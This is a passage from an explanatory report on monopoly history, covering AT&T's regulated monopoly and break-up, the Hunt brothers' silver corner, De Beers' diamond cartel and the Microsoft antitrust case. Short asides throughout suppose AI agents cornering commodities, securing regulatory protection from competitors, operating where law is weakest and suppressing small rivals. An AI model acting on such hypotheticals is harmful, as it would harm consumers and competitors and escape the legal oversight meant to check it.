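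Bell was also buying competing exchanges, which exposed it to antitrust suits and to calls for the government to take over the network. Vail responded by inviting regulation. In his annual reports, he argued that competing exchanges made customers pay twice and that only a single company could connect everyone. If the public feared monopoly prices, he argued, a commission of experts could supervise them. He wanted protection in return, writing in the 1909 report that "if there is to be control, there should be protection". A year later he explained that he meant protection from competitors who served only the profitable part of the market.

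In 1910 Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, authority over interstate telephone companies. Gabel found no mention of telephones in the committee hearings, because a member added them to the bill on the floor of the House. Over the next 24 years the commission dealt with telephone rates in only four cases, none of them important. Thirty-one states set up their own telephone regulation between 1910 and 1920, and several of their commissions encouraged competing companies to merge.

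### The Kingsbury Commitment

On 19 December 1913, AT&T's vice-president Nathan Kingsbury sent the Attorney General a letter that removed the immediate threat of a federal antitrust case. In the letter, known as the **Kingsbury Commitment**, AT&T promised to sell its controlling stake in the Western Union telegraph company, to stop buying competing telephone companies and to let independents use its long-distance lines. President Wilson called the offer "very gratifying" in a letter to the Attorney General the same day (Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*).

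The promise about long-distance lines was worth much less than it seemed. It covered only calls between exchanges more than fifty miles apart, which left out about 95% of all calls. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge, and Bell's customers could not use the connection to call the independent's customers. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted these terms.

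The ban on purchases had more effect, but it did not last. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* recounts that the Attorney General allowed local mergers in 1914, and a 1917 reinterpretation let AT&T buy competitors if it sold as many telephones to other independents. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which let competing telephone companies merge. Many independents had asked for it because they were short of money and Bell was the obvious buyer. The companies had moved from competition to legal monopoly in eight years, mostly with the sellers' consent.

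### Did the monopoly extend service?

AT&T and many regulators later credited the regulated monopoly with bringing the telephone to everyone. Long-distance charges helped pay for local service, and rural customers paid less than their lines cost. By the early 1980s, 92% of households had a telephone.

Mueller disputes this history. By "universal service", Vail meant that any telephone user should be able to call any other, and subsidies for poorer or rural households came much later. Competition first brought the telephone to small towns and farms, because each network needed to offer places that the other could not. The growth figures support him. The number of Bell telephones grew by 21.5% a year from 1895 to 1906, compared with 9.6% from 1907 to 1912, although some slowing was likely as the network got bigger.

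Vail pointed out that Bell had also cut its prices where it had no competitor. In those towns its average charge to businesses fell from $68.10 to $36.00 between 1894 and 1909, nearly the same percentage drop as elsewhere. He attributed the cuts to the company's own savings. Gabel answers that Bell had made no comparable cuts while it held the patents. A competitor could also have entered any of those towns at short notice, which would have given Bell a reason to keep prices down.

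Gabel and Mueller both think that competition served customers well, but they disagree about why it ended. Gabel blames Bell's purchases, its influence with bankers and a "protectionist" regulatory policy that Bell had helped write. He thinks an early duty to connect would have left a more balanced industry. Mueller replies that a connected independent in Mt. Sterling would have had no reason to build a second line to Lexington. In his view, the monopoly arose largely because customers wanted a single network. In Buffalo, for example, Bell had nearly three times as many subscribers as its competitor by 1916, and the competitor was shrinking as people switched to the larger network. State and federal governments could have blocked the mergers, but city councils and voters often supported them.

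Mueller is probably right about the 1890s, when most small towns had no telephones and refusing to connect gave both sides a reason to build. His argument is weaker for the years after 1910. By then the networks overlapped, and a duty to connect on fair terms could have let all customers call each other without putting the networks under one owner. Several states tried this, but courts in some of them, including California's in 1913, struck down the orders as confiscation of property.

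### Hush-A-Phone and the 1956 decree

In 1934 Congress moved telephone regulation to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Bell's filed terms of service forbade customers from attaching to a telephone anything the company had not supplied. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear. AT&T objected to it and the FCC sided with AT&T, but in *Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (1956) a federal appeals court overruled the agency, holding that customers may use their telephones in ways that benefit them and do not harm the public.

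In the same year the government settled a much larger case. It had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, because Bell's local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which left other manufacturers with almost no customers. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, lobbied against a break-up. The settlement was a **consent decree**, a court order that settles a government case on terms the defendant accepts. Bell kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and license its existing patents free of charge. There were 7,820 of these patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired patents in the country.

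Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how other inventors used the free patents. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the 1949 suit with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same year, technical class and number of citations up to 1949. New patents must cite the earlier ones they build on, so extra citations to Bell's patents after the decree suggest extra inventions.

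Citations of the Bell patents by other companies rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations, over the first five years. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% among large, older companies. A check on companies that gained nothing from the decree found no increase. Citations are a rough measure, partly because patent examiners add some of them, but that should affect both groups alike.

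None of the gain came in telecommunications, the industry the suit was about, because manufacturers could now copy Bell's telephone designs for free but still could not sell telephones to Bell's local companies. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, confirmed that the increase was lasting but occurred only in other industries.

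### Carterfone, MCI and the break-up

The next challenge came from Thomas Carter, a Texan who sold a device that linked two-way radios to the telephone network. The user rested an ordinary handset in a cradle, so the device had no electrical connection to Bell's lines, but AT&T still told customers they could not use it. In its *Carterfone* decision of 1968, the FCC ruled the ban unlawful. AT&T then required customers with their own equipment to rent a protective device from the telephone company. The FCC did not replace that requirement with technical standards open to any manufacturer until the late 1970s.

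Long-distance service opened in much the same way. Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI) planned to carry business calls between Chicago and St. Louis by radio, which did not need a wire along the whole route. The FCC approved the plan in August 1969 over the objections of AT&T and Western Union. But MCI still needed Bell's local lines to reach its customers' offices. It sued AT&T over access to them, and the court's decision set out a four-part test for when a monopolist must share a facility.

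The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974 under section 2 of the Sherman Act. It alleged that Bell had refused to connect competing long-distance companies to its local networks, refused to connect other manufacturers' equipment, and steered its local companies' purchases to Western Electric. Bell had more than 85% of local service, 85% of long-distance service and 82% of the equipment market. The trial began in 1981, and AT&T agreed to a second consent decree on 8 January 1982. On 1 January 1984 the local companies left AT&T and became seven regional firms. They had to give all long-distance companies equal access and could not make equipment. Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

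Many people feared that the breakup would harm Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested that fear with patent records in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022). They compared technical fields in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with closely related fields in which it had not. Patenting in the two groups followed the same trend until 1982. From then until 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year (95% confidence interval 7 to 31%) in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted, or about 1,065 extra patents a year.

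To estimate the effect on Bell itself, the study compared Bell's patenting with a weighted average of patenting by IBM, Kodak and General Electric, with the weights chosen to match Bell's record before the break-up. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this average, a fall of 24%, but their number of highly cited patents rose. IBM accounts for almost half of the average, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it settled with AT&T. If that encouraged IBM to patent more, the study overstates Bell's decline.

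Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, and the 1980s were good years for electronics generally. But research spending in telecommunications also jumped after the break-up, and the same method shows a 15% rise in oil patents after the break-up of Standard Oil. Bell had sometimes withheld inventions. One of its engineers, Clarence Hickman, built an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it secret because they thought people would make fewer calls if someone might record them.

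### Supervision as a defence

Regulation protected Bell from antitrust law as well as from competitors. Stanley Barnes, who had handled the 1949 case, defended its settlement by saying it was enough to confine Bell to a regulated industry, where regulators could prevent excessive prices. When the government sued again in 1974, AT&T argued that the antitrust court had no authority over the conduct in question because the FCC already supervised it. The court did not reject this argument until 1978.

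William Baxter, the official who negotiated the break-up, thought regulation had made the problem worse. When regulators cap the price of local calls, a company can't profit much from its local monopoly directly. But if every other telephone business depends on its local lines, the company can keep competitors out of long-distance service and equipment and earn the profit there. The FCC spent decades trying to prevent this.

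An AI agent that had lawfully bought most of a region's data centres could make Vail's offer without deceiving anyone. It would accept price controls and a duty to serve all customers, and ask in return that nobody else be licensed to build. Officials would have good reasons to agree, especially if their own departments used the data centres, as the Defense Department used Bell Laboratories. The price controls would do little harm by themselves, but the ban on new competitors could keep the agent's owner in control long after a cheaper or better alternative appeared.

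## Cornering a commodity: the Hunts' silver and De Beers' diamonds

Standard Oil and the Bell System owned refineries, pipelines and telephone exchanges that took decades to build. A trader can gain power over a price in a few months without producing anything. In a **corner**, a trader controls enough of a commodity's available supply to dictate its price. The brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, came close to cornering silver in the winter of 1979-80, then lost more than $1 billion. De Beers controlled the supply of rough (uncut) diamonds for about a century.

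### Sellers who cannot find the metal

Most corners depend on **futures contracts**, in which a seller promises to deliver a fixed amount of a commodity in a named month at a price agreed today. A silver contract covered 5,000 ounces, and the seller had to deliver bars held in an exchange-licensed warehouse. Few sellers expect to deliver. They normally get out before delivery is due by buying an identical contract, often from someone who doesn't want to receive the metal.

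Suppose the licensed warehouses hold 100 bars. A trader buys 60 of them and holds contracts for delivery of another 80. The sellers of those contracts can find at most 40 bars in the warehouses, so they are 40 short. Unless they can bring in metal from outside in time, they have to buy bars from the trader or pay to be released from the contracts, at a price the trader can set.

The real figures at the end of December 1979 were similar. Berkovitz (2010), general counsel of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees futures markets, gave them in his testimony *Speculative Position Limits and Metals*. The Hunts and a second group of traders owned more than half of the deliverable silver in depositories licensed by Comex, the New York metals exchange. They also held contracts for March delivery equal to 122% of all the silver there. Other owners held less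 than half of that silver, so sellers had to get an amount equal to the remaining 72% or more from outside the depositories or from the two groups themselves.

### How much a smaller supply raises the price

The **elasticity of demand** is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The percentage rise in price is roughly the percentage cut in supply divided by the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.2 and supply falls by 10%, the price rises by about 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50%. A seller who controls the whole supply then sells 90% as much at about 1.5 times the price, which raises revenue by about 35%.

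The calculation is much less attractive for someone with a small share. Let s be the holder's share of supply, x the fraction of total supply the holder keeps back, and e the elasticity. The holder's revenue goes from s to

(s − x)(1 + x/e).

Withholding a small amount raises the holder's revenue only if their share of supply, s, is larger than the elasticity of demand, e. If total supply is 100 units at a price of 1 and the elasticity is 0.2, withholding 10 units raises the price to 1.5. A holder with 90% of supply then sells 80 units at 1.5 instead of 90 at 1, and earns a third more. A holder with 15% sells 5 units at 1.5 instead of 15 at 1, and loses half their revenue, while the other sellers get the higher price. The small holder gains only by selling the hoard later, before the price falls.

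The rule of thumb works for small cuts over short periods. If the elasticity e stays at 0.2 at every price, cutting supply by a fraction x multiplies the price by (1 − x)^(−1/e). A 10% cut then raises the price by 69%, and halving the supply multiplies it by 32, whereas the rule of thumb gives 3.5. Given more time, buyers find substitutes and owners bring out old stock, so the price rises less. The rule also fails near a delivery date, because sellers who must deliver will pay almost anything. Their elasticity is close to zero, and the price depends on the penalty for default and the exchange's rules.

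### From $2 to $50 an ounce

The Hunts began buying silver in the early 1970s at about $2 an ounce, convinced that it was underpriced. By 1974 the brothers had about 50 million ounces. The price passed $6, then fell back when Mexico sold 55 million ounces. The fullest account of the Hunts' silver buying and its aftermath is *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff report by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

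In July 1979 they set up a Bermuda company with two Saudi partners and began buying much faster.

| Date | Price per ounce | Events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 July 1979 | about $9 | The brothers and their company hold 123 million ounces |
| 31 December 1979 | $34.45 | They hold 195 million ounces |
| 17 January 1980 | just over $50 | Peak price |
| 22 January 1980 | $34.00 | First full day after Comex stops new buying |
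| 10 March 1980 | $29.75 | A second fall begins |
| 27 March 1980 | $10.80 | Brokers sell the Hunts' contracts |

The 195 million ounces equalled about 15% of the world's silver stocks. Roughly half of it was in futures contracts, which require only a deposit. At the end of 1979, a deposit of $30,000 controlled a contract worth more than $170,000. Brokers settle gains and losses on futures in cash every day, so the Hunts received about $97 million for each dollar the price of silver rose and would have to pay the same amount for each dollar it fell. They had received some $1.4 billion this way by the end of the year.

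Even sellers who owned plenty of silver were in trouble. The metals dealer Phibro had sold futures to protect itself in case its silver lost value. As the price rose, it had to pay out cash on those futures every day, but it could not collect its profit on the metal until it sold it. One of its executives feared it might need another $3 billion. In mid-January, Phibro agreed to sell the Hunts 28.5 million ounces for about $1.04 billion and to take over some of their futures contracts, which cancelled its own. The Hunts promised to pay $434 million of the price on 31 March.

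### The exchanges change the rules

The Commodity Exchange Act already outlawed manipulation, but when the Hunts began their big purchases, no rule limited how many silver contracts a trader could hold. In October 1979 the CFTC's staff warned that the Hunts might own as much as half the silver traded on the main exchanges in Chicago and New York. According to ThinkAdvisor's *The Silver Crisis* (2009), the agency's commissioners were divided and did nothing.

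The exchanges acted first. The Chicago Board of Trade limited traders to 600 contracts in October 1979. On 7 January 1980 Comex set a limit of 2,000 contracts, or 10 million ounces, with no more than 500 for the nearest delivery months. On 21 January it began accepting only orders that closed an existing position or hedged a genuine business risk. The price fell by about $10 the next day. In February Comex doubled the deposit on the largest positions to $60,000 a contract.

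High prices were also undermining the corner. Industrial users bought less silver, and owners who had never thought of selling began to sell. The Hunts still kept taking delivery of silver and borrowed to pay for it. Their silver debts rose from $522 million on 17 January to $1.4 billion on 27 March. Several banks refused to lend to them, including Barclays, which reasoned that selling so much silver after a default would lower the value of its collateral.

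By 26 March the brothers had stopped paying their brokers. The price fell to $10.80 the next day, which traders later called Silver Thursday, and brokers sold most of the Hunts' futures within two days. The CFTC voted on 28 March not to suspend trading. Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, discussed with bankers that weekend whether the default could set off a wider financial crisis. Thirteen banks eventually lent $1.1 billion to Placid Oil, which the Hunt family's trusts owned, and Placid paid off the brothers' debts. Phibro's parent company accepted silver and a share of some Arctic oil licences instead of cash.

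The CFTC approved the exchanges' limits in April 1980 and later made limits compulsory for all futures markets. A 1999 rule capped positions in the delivery month at a quarter of the estimated deliverable supply. Federal limits now apply to 25 commodities, five of them metals, according to *CFTC adopts new rules on position limits for derivatives*, a summary by the law firm Katten. These limits restrict contracts, so anyone may still buy the metal itself, and they don't apply to private deals such as large advance purchases of memory chips.

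### The verdict, eight years later

The CFTC charged the Hunts with manipulation in 1985, five years after the crash. Minpeco, a Peruvian minerals company that had sold silver futures and lost heavily as the price rose, had sued them in 1981. In August 1988 the jury in that case found that the brothers had manipulated and monopolized the market and committed fraud. Time's *Big Bill for a Bullion Binge* put the damages at $63 million, which antitrust law tripled to $189 million. Earlier settlements reduced the bill to $134 million. Comex was able to set its limit more than eight and a half years before the verdict because it didn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

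The Hunts' 15% of the world's silver was far too little for a monopoly. The jury accepted a much narrower market, consisting of three expiring contracts and the warehouse silver that sellers could deliver on them. Judge Lasker explained in *Minpeco, S.A. v. Hunt*, when he refused to overturn the verdict, that whether that narrower market was valid depended on how long it took to make outside silver deliverable. Minpeco's expert testified that it took a few weeks, while defence witnesses said very little time.

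Lasker also let the jury add the defendants' holdings together only if it found that they had acted jointly. He ruled that similar trading alone did not prove that two other silver traders, Dale and Gordon Huddleston, had joined the conspiracy. A thousand copies of one AI agent, each buying for a different owner, might together hold most of a commodity without having agreed to anything. Under Lasker's instruction, a jury would have to judge each holding separately.

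### Were the Hunts investing?

The brothers said they simply thought silver was a good investment. In The New American (1986), Herbert Hunt blamed the exchanges for the crash. He argued that higher deposits had kept small buyers out and position limits had forced large holders to sell, which left him "a seller without buyers". The Hunts and others also claimed that exchange governors had acted out of self-interest, because some of them, or their employers, had sold silver futures and were losing money as the price rose. The CFTC reported in 1982 that it had found no evidence proving a conflict of interest, though its investigation was still open.

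Some of the record supports the brothers. They had been buying since silver cost $2 and kept buying as the price fell, which would be strange for someone who planned to squeeze the sellers and leave. Gold also nearly tripled between July 1979 and January 1980, when inflation was high and many people were buying precious metals, but silver rose more than fivefold. With an elasticity of 0.2, keeping 15% of supply off the market would raise the price by between 75 and 125%. Much of the remaining rise probably came from the squeeze on sellers and from speculators who bought because the price was going up.

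The Hunts probably began as investors, but by late 1979 they had a position that let them squeeze sellers, whether or not they had planned to. Whether they planned it matters legally, because manipulation requires intent. An AI agent could reach the same position by following an instruction to buy whatever looks cheap, and a prosecutor would then have to find intent in the agent's records or in its owner's mind.

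### How De Beers controlled diamonds

De Beers controlled the diamond market by owning or buying nearly all the stones, and its control did not depend on a delivery deadline. Cecil Rhodes founded the company at Kimberley, South Africa, in 1880, according to Africa Confidential's *De Beers discounts are for ever* (2026). In 1888 he merged it with his main competitor, and the combined company soon mined about 90% of the world's diamonds.

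Prospectors then found diamonds in places that De Beers didn't own, including Namibia and the Congo. Ernest Oppenheimer, who became chairman in 1929, dealt with this by buying other companies' diamonds as well as their mines. Producers signed exclusive contracts to sell through De Beers' organisation in London, which gave each of them a quota. Even the Soviet Union sold through it from about 1960. About ten times a year, De Beers offered boxes of stones to invited dealers at a price it set. A dealer who refused too often risked losing the invitation.

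When demand was weak, De Beers closed mines and put stones in its vaults. By the late 1990s the stockpile was worth nearly $5 billion. The Hunts had paid for their silver largely with loans and with cash they gained as the price rose, so a fall in the price ruined them. De Beers could wait for years because it could pay for much of its stockpile out of past profits.

Like the railways in their cartel, each diamond producer could gain by breaking the agreement, so De Beers had to make leaving expensive. When Zaire began selling independently in 1981, similar stones flooded the market, by most accounts from De Beers' stockpile. Their price collapsed, and Zaire returned to De Beers within two years.

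### New mines, antitrust cases and factories

De Beers could not punish every producer that sold outside its London channel at once. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia sold more of its diamonds outside the channel. Australia's Argyle mine, which produced more stones than any other, left the channel in 1996, and a large Canadian mine opened in 1998. Common estimates put De Beers' share of world sales at 85 to 90% in the late 1980s, about 65% in 2000 and under 40% by the early 2010s. In 2000 the company said it would stop supporting the market price by itself, and it began selling off most of its stockpile.

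American antitrust law had little effect on De Beers for decades because the company kept its offices and sales out of the United States. A 1945 government case failed because the court found it had no jurisdiction over the company. In 2004 De Beers pleaded guilty to fixing the price of industrial diamonds and paid a $10 million fine, and it later paid $295 million to settle lawsuits by American buyers. In 2006 it promised the European Commission that it would stop buying from Alrosa, the main Russian producer, by 2009. That promise removed one way to regain control of the market, but De Beers' control had already weakened, mostly because of new mines. The owner of an AI agent could also choose to do business where the law is weakest, at least for resources that buyers can use from abroad.

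Laboratory-grown diamonds then weakened the strategy of limiting supply from mines, because factories can make stones with the same chemistry and crystal structure, and can make more whenever the price rises. De Beers started its own laboratory-grown brand, Lightbox, in 2018 and sold the stones cheaply, partly to persuade customers that they were a different product. *Consortium moves to finalise De Beers acquisition from Anglo American* (Mckay, 2026) reports that De Beers has since closed the business. De Beers' average price fell by 32% in the first half of 2026, to $105 a carat, and it made an operating loss of $113 million before depreciation. Part of the fall in price reflects a cheaper mix of stones, since IDEX's *Are Diamond Prices Really Rising?* puts the drop in the company's price index at 16%.

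In September De Beers' chief executive, Al Cook, said that mine closures were reducing the supply of natural diamonds by more than 10% and that prices had begun to recover. With an elasticity of 0.2, a cut that size would once have raised the price by half. But in July the company had lowered its prices and dropped nearly a third of its contracted buyers. Diamond World's *De Beers’ Rough Diamond Sales Volume Rises 71% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that De Beers sold 71% more carats in the third quarter than a year earlier, while revenue rose by only 4%. De Beers was now earning more by selling more diamonds, whereas for most of its history it had made money by limiting sales to keep prices high.

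The mining group Anglo American has been trying to sell its 85% stake in De Beers since 2024. Botswana, where De Beers mines many of its diamonds, holds the other 15%. On 9 November 2026 Botswana's president said that the Global Diamond Consortium, led by former De Beers chief executive Gareth Penny, had won the bidding and that Botswana would double its stake to 30%. Angola expects to pay about $180 million for 10%, which would value the company at about $1.8 billion, according to MiningMX's *Angola to pay $180m for 10% stake in De Beers* (2026). Anglo American valued it at $12.75 billion in 2011, according to Ncube's *De Beers Set to Sell for US$1 Billion* (2026). The parties had not announced a binding agreement by late November.

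Namibia is also due to take a stake in De Beers, so the governments of three diamond-mining countries would each own part of it. They could agree to mine less, as Oppenheimer's suppliers did, but factories could replace whatever they held back with synthetic diamonds.

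## Microsoft: the operating system, PC makers and the browser

De Beers had to buy diamonds year after year to keep control of its market. Microsoft's monopoly of operating systems for personal computers (PCs) was cheaper to maintain, because thousands of other companies strengthened it by writing programs for Windows. An operating system is the software that runs a computer's hardware and lets other programs use it. *Exclusionary Behavior in the Market for Operating System Software* (Woroch, Warren-Boulton and Baseman, 1998) reports that Microsoft paid only $100,000 in 1980 for the rights to a simple operating system. IBM chose it, under the name MS-DOS, for its first PC in 1981, and other manufacturers adopted it so their machines would work like IBM's. Windows began in 1985 as a graphical layer on top of MS-DOS.

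### Why developers and users both chose Windows

An operating system contains thousands of ready-made routines, such as one for drawing a box on the screen, that save developers from writing their own. These differ between systems, so a program written for Windows won't run on another system until its developer adapts it, which is slow and expensive. Programs are expensive to write but cost almost nothing to copy, so developers want as many buyers as possible and write first for the system with the most users. Users, in turn, choose the system with the most programs. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who tried the government's main case against Microsoft, called this loop the **applications barrier to entry** in his 1999 *Findings of Fact* for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

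Windows had more than 70,000 programs. Buyers need only some of them but can't be sure which they will want in a few years, so the system with the widest choice is the safest. Apple's had about 12,000 and still could not attract enough users to limit Microsoft's prices. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars persuading developers to write for its system, OS/2 Warp. OS/2 Warp got 2,500 programs and a tenth of the market at its peak, and IBM stopped trying to win over developers in 1996. Even IBM's PC division needed Windows. In 1995 IBM calculated that the division would lose 70 to 90% of its sales without Windows 95.

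Jackson found that Microsoft's share of operating systems for PCs with Intel-compatible processors had been above 90% every year for a decade, and at least 95% for the last couple of years. With Apple's computers included, it was still well above 80%.

Programs written for Windows did not run on other operating systems, so Microsoft could keep its advantage without refusing anyone, whereas the Bell System had to refuse connections to smaller networks. The appeals court later accepted that Microsoft may have won its monopoly fairly, and the legal dispute was about what the company did to keep it.

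### A fee on every machine

From 1988 Microsoft persuaded many PC makers to sign **per-processor licences**, which required them to pay Microsoft for every machine they shipped with a given type of processor, whether or not it contained Microsoft's software. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (1994) shows that such licences' share of MS-DOS sales to PC makers rose from 20% in the 1989 financial year to 60% in 1993.

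The average fee for MS-DOS under these licences was about $15 in 1992. Suppose a rival offers its system for $10.

| Cost to the PC maker, per machine | Pays per copy | Pays per processor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With MS-DOS | $15 | $15 |
| With the rival system | $10 | $25 |
| Rival wins if buyers think it is | no more than $5 worse | more than $10 better |

Let p be Microsoft's fee, m the rival's price and q the extra value that buyers see in the rival system. A manufacturer that pays Microsoft per copy will switch if q is greater than m − p. One that pays per processor owes p either way, so it will switch only if q is greater than m. Under a per-processor licence, a manufacturer would therefore have no reason to switch to a system that was only as good as MS-DOS, even if it were free.

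PC makers signed the per-processor licence because Microsoft charged much more per copy to those that refused. Suppose it charged $15 a machine with the licence and $25 a copy without it. A manufacturer that wanted MS-DOS on 90 of every 100 machines, and the rival's system at $10 a copy on the other ten, would pay $2,350 without the licence. With the licence, it could put MS-DOS on all 100 for $1,500. Like the mill owners who signed with the bakery, each manufacturer saved money, and together they closed most of the market to other systems.

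The main victim was DR-DOS, a rival system whose version 5.0, released in April 1990, won praise from reviewers. DR-DOS had 10% of new shipments by the end of that year but only about 3% in 1993. The licences were one cause of the decline. Microsoft also announced a competing version of MS-DOS within a month of DR-DOS 5.0's release, which persuaded some buyers to wait, although the new version took more than a year to come out. In addition, a test version of Windows displayed an error message to people using DR-DOS, even though Windows ran on it. An AI agent forbidden to deceive could have offered the licences but could not have shown that message.

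One defence of the licences is that extra copies cost Microsoft almost nothing, so it is efficient for a PC maker to pay a lump sum and install as many as it likes. Woroch and colleagues reply that the lump sum depended on expected shipments, so a PC maker that sold more machines would pay more in its next contract. One of those colleagues, Warren-Boulton, later testified for the government against Microsoft, but this point seems right.

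### The 1994 settlement

South Korea banned per-processor licences in May 1992, and Microsoft responded by offering steep discounts there to customers who bought close to the total number of copies they needed. If the price drops sharply at 95,000 copies, a manufacturer that needs 100,000 and installs a rival's system on 10,000 machines loses the discount on the other 90,000. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission began investigating in 1990 but twice split 2–2 on whether to act. The Justice Department then took over and settled with Microsoft on 15 July 1994.

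The settlement banned per-processor licences, minimum purchases and licences longer than a year, although a PC maker could renew for a second year. It also barred Microsoft from requiring PC makers to take another product to get Windows. Microsoft admitted nothing, and no court ever ruled on whether the licences had been illegal. The government said it allowed volume discounts because it had no evidence that Microsoft had misused them. That is surprising given what had happened in Korea.

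*Undocumented Corner*, a column in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, said in 1994 that the ban had come "about four years too late". Microsoft's shares rose on the first day of trading after the settlement.

### Why a browser threatened an operating system

In December 1994 a new company, Netscape, released Navigator, a program for viewing web pages. Navigator also contained routines that other developers could use. Software like this, which runs on top of an operating system and supports other programs, is called **middleware**.

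A word processor that used only Navigator's routines would run on any computer that had Navigator, and Netscape had adapted Navigator to more than fifteen operating systems. If enough developers wrote programs this way, a user could buy a cheaper system than Windows and give up nothing. Navigator could also grow despite the applications barrier, because people installed it alongside Windows rather than in place of it. Java, a programming language and set of tools from Sun Microsystems, had the same potential, and Netscape agreed to include it with every copy of Navigator.

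The threat was still remote, because Windows 98 offered developers nearly 10,000 routines, while Navigator and Java together offered fewer than 1,000. But Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, warned his managers in May 1995 that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system". According to the government's complaint, summarised in Internet News' *Complete Text Of DOJ/Microsoft Antitrust Suit*, Microsoft proposed that month that the two companies divide the browser market, and Netscape refused.

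### The campaign against Netscape and Java

The cheapest ways to distribute a browser were to have PC makers install it and to have internet providers include it with their own software. Microsoft used contracts to keep Navigator out of both channels.

Microsoft's Windows licences forbade PC makers to remove the icon for its browser, Internet Explorer, or change what customers saw when they first switched on the machine. A manufacturer could still add Netscape's Navigator, but a second browser would confuse some customers, and the manufacturer would have to pay for their support calls. Hewlett-Packard told Microsoft in 1997 that it would have chosen another supplier if there had been one.

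Microsoft gave Internet Explorer to internet providers free and paid them for customers who used it. The leading providers also agreed to promote Internet Explorer exclusively and to limit how often they shipped Netscape Navigator, in return for a place on the Windows desktop. Fourteen of the fifteen largest providers in North America signed such deals. America Online (AOL), the most important of them, could ship Navigator to no more than 15% of its subscribers. Google later paid cash for similar default placement.

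Apple was in serious trouble in 1997 and depended on the Macintosh version of Microsoft Office. Gates called Apple's chief executive to ask how they should announce that Microsoft was cancelling Mac Office. Within a month, Apple had agreed to make Internet Explorer its default browser, and Microsoft had promised to keep updating Office for five years.

Microsoft also built the browser into Windows. In Windows 98 it took Internet Explorer off the list of programs that users could remove, and put browser code in the same files as essential system code, so that deleting those files would cripple the computer. Windows 98 sometimes opened Internet Explorer even when the user had chosen another browser.

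Microsoft's version of Java ran programs faster on Windows but was incompatible with Sun's. Microsoft's programming tools led developers to believe their software would run on every system, when it ran only on Windows. The company also threatened to withhold support for Intel's technologies until Intel stopped helping Sun.

### The 2001 ruling, claim by claim

The Justice Department and a group of states sued in May 1998, and Jackson ruled largely in their favour in April 2000. On appeal, all seven judges joined the D.C. Circuit's decision in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). For each practice, they asked whether it harmed competition, then whether Microsoft had a legitimate justification and, if so, whether the harm outweighed the benefit.

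| Claim | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monopolization: restrictions on PC makers | Upheld, with one exception | They kept rival browsers off new PCs. Microsoft could, however, stop PC makers from automatically replacing the whole Windows desktop. |
| Monopolization: making Internet Explorer hard to remove | Upheld | Microsoft offered no justification. |
| Monopolization: overriding the user's choice of browser | Reversed | Microsoft gave technical reasons, and the government did not rebut them. |
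| Monopolization: free browsers and payments to internet providers | Reversed | Even a monopolist may offer an attractive price. |
| Monopolization: exclusive deals with internet providers, software developers and Apple | Upheld | They closed important routes to users, without a justification that helped competition. |
| Monopolization: deals with website publishers | Reversed | The government showed no substantial effect on Navigator. |
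| Monopolization: an incompatible version of Java | Reversed | It ran programs faster. |
| Monopolization: exclusive Java deals, misleading tools and threats to Intel | Upheld | They protected the monopoly, and Microsoft could not justify them. |
| Monopolization: the campaign as a whole | Reversed | Jackson had identified no further harmful acts. |
| Attempt to monopolize browsers | Reversed | The government had not defined a browser market or shown that it was hard to enter. |
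| Tying the browser to Windows | Sent back | Jackson had applied a nearly automatic ban instead of weighing harm against benefit. |

Jackson had already rejected a separate claim that the exclusive contracts violated section 1 of the Sherman Act, and the government did not appeal that ruling. Courts usually find that such contracts violate section 1 only if they close off roughly 40 or 50% of a market. The appeals court held that a monopolist's contracts can violate section 2 even if they close off a smaller share.

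Of the practices the court condemned, only the one involving the Java tools deceived anyone. An AI agent that never lied could have carried out nearly all the others. An agent told to obey the law would have had to predict how judges would rule on each practice, and a federal judge with a full trial record got several wrong.

The ruling also bears on whether a company is liable for a plan that its AI agent made and no employee understood. The court said it looked at the effect of a monopolist's conduct, and considered intent only as a guide to the likely effect. Contracts that shut out rivals for no good business reason could therefore be illegal regardless of what anyone intended. A charge of *attempted* monopolization still requires specific intent.

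### How much causation the government had to prove

Microsoft argued that the government had never shown that Microsoft's conduct was the reason it still had a monopoly. Jackson himself had found too little evidence that, without that conduct, Navigator and Java would have brought real competition to operating systems.

The court answered that nobody can reconstruct how a young technology would have developed. It required only that shutting out such threats could reasonably contribute a great deal to keeping a monopoly, and that Navigator and Java were such threats at the time. The judges called their own test "rather edentulous", meaning toothless, but reasoned that a stricter test would encourage monopolists to act against rivals earlier, before they had grown enough to prove anything. This reasoning would matter for an AI agent that could identify promising competitors while they were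 still tiny.

The court applied the lenient test only to whether Microsoft had broken the law. Before ordering a break-up, it wanted clearer evidence that the company's conduct had created or preserved the monopoly.

### The break-up order and the final decree

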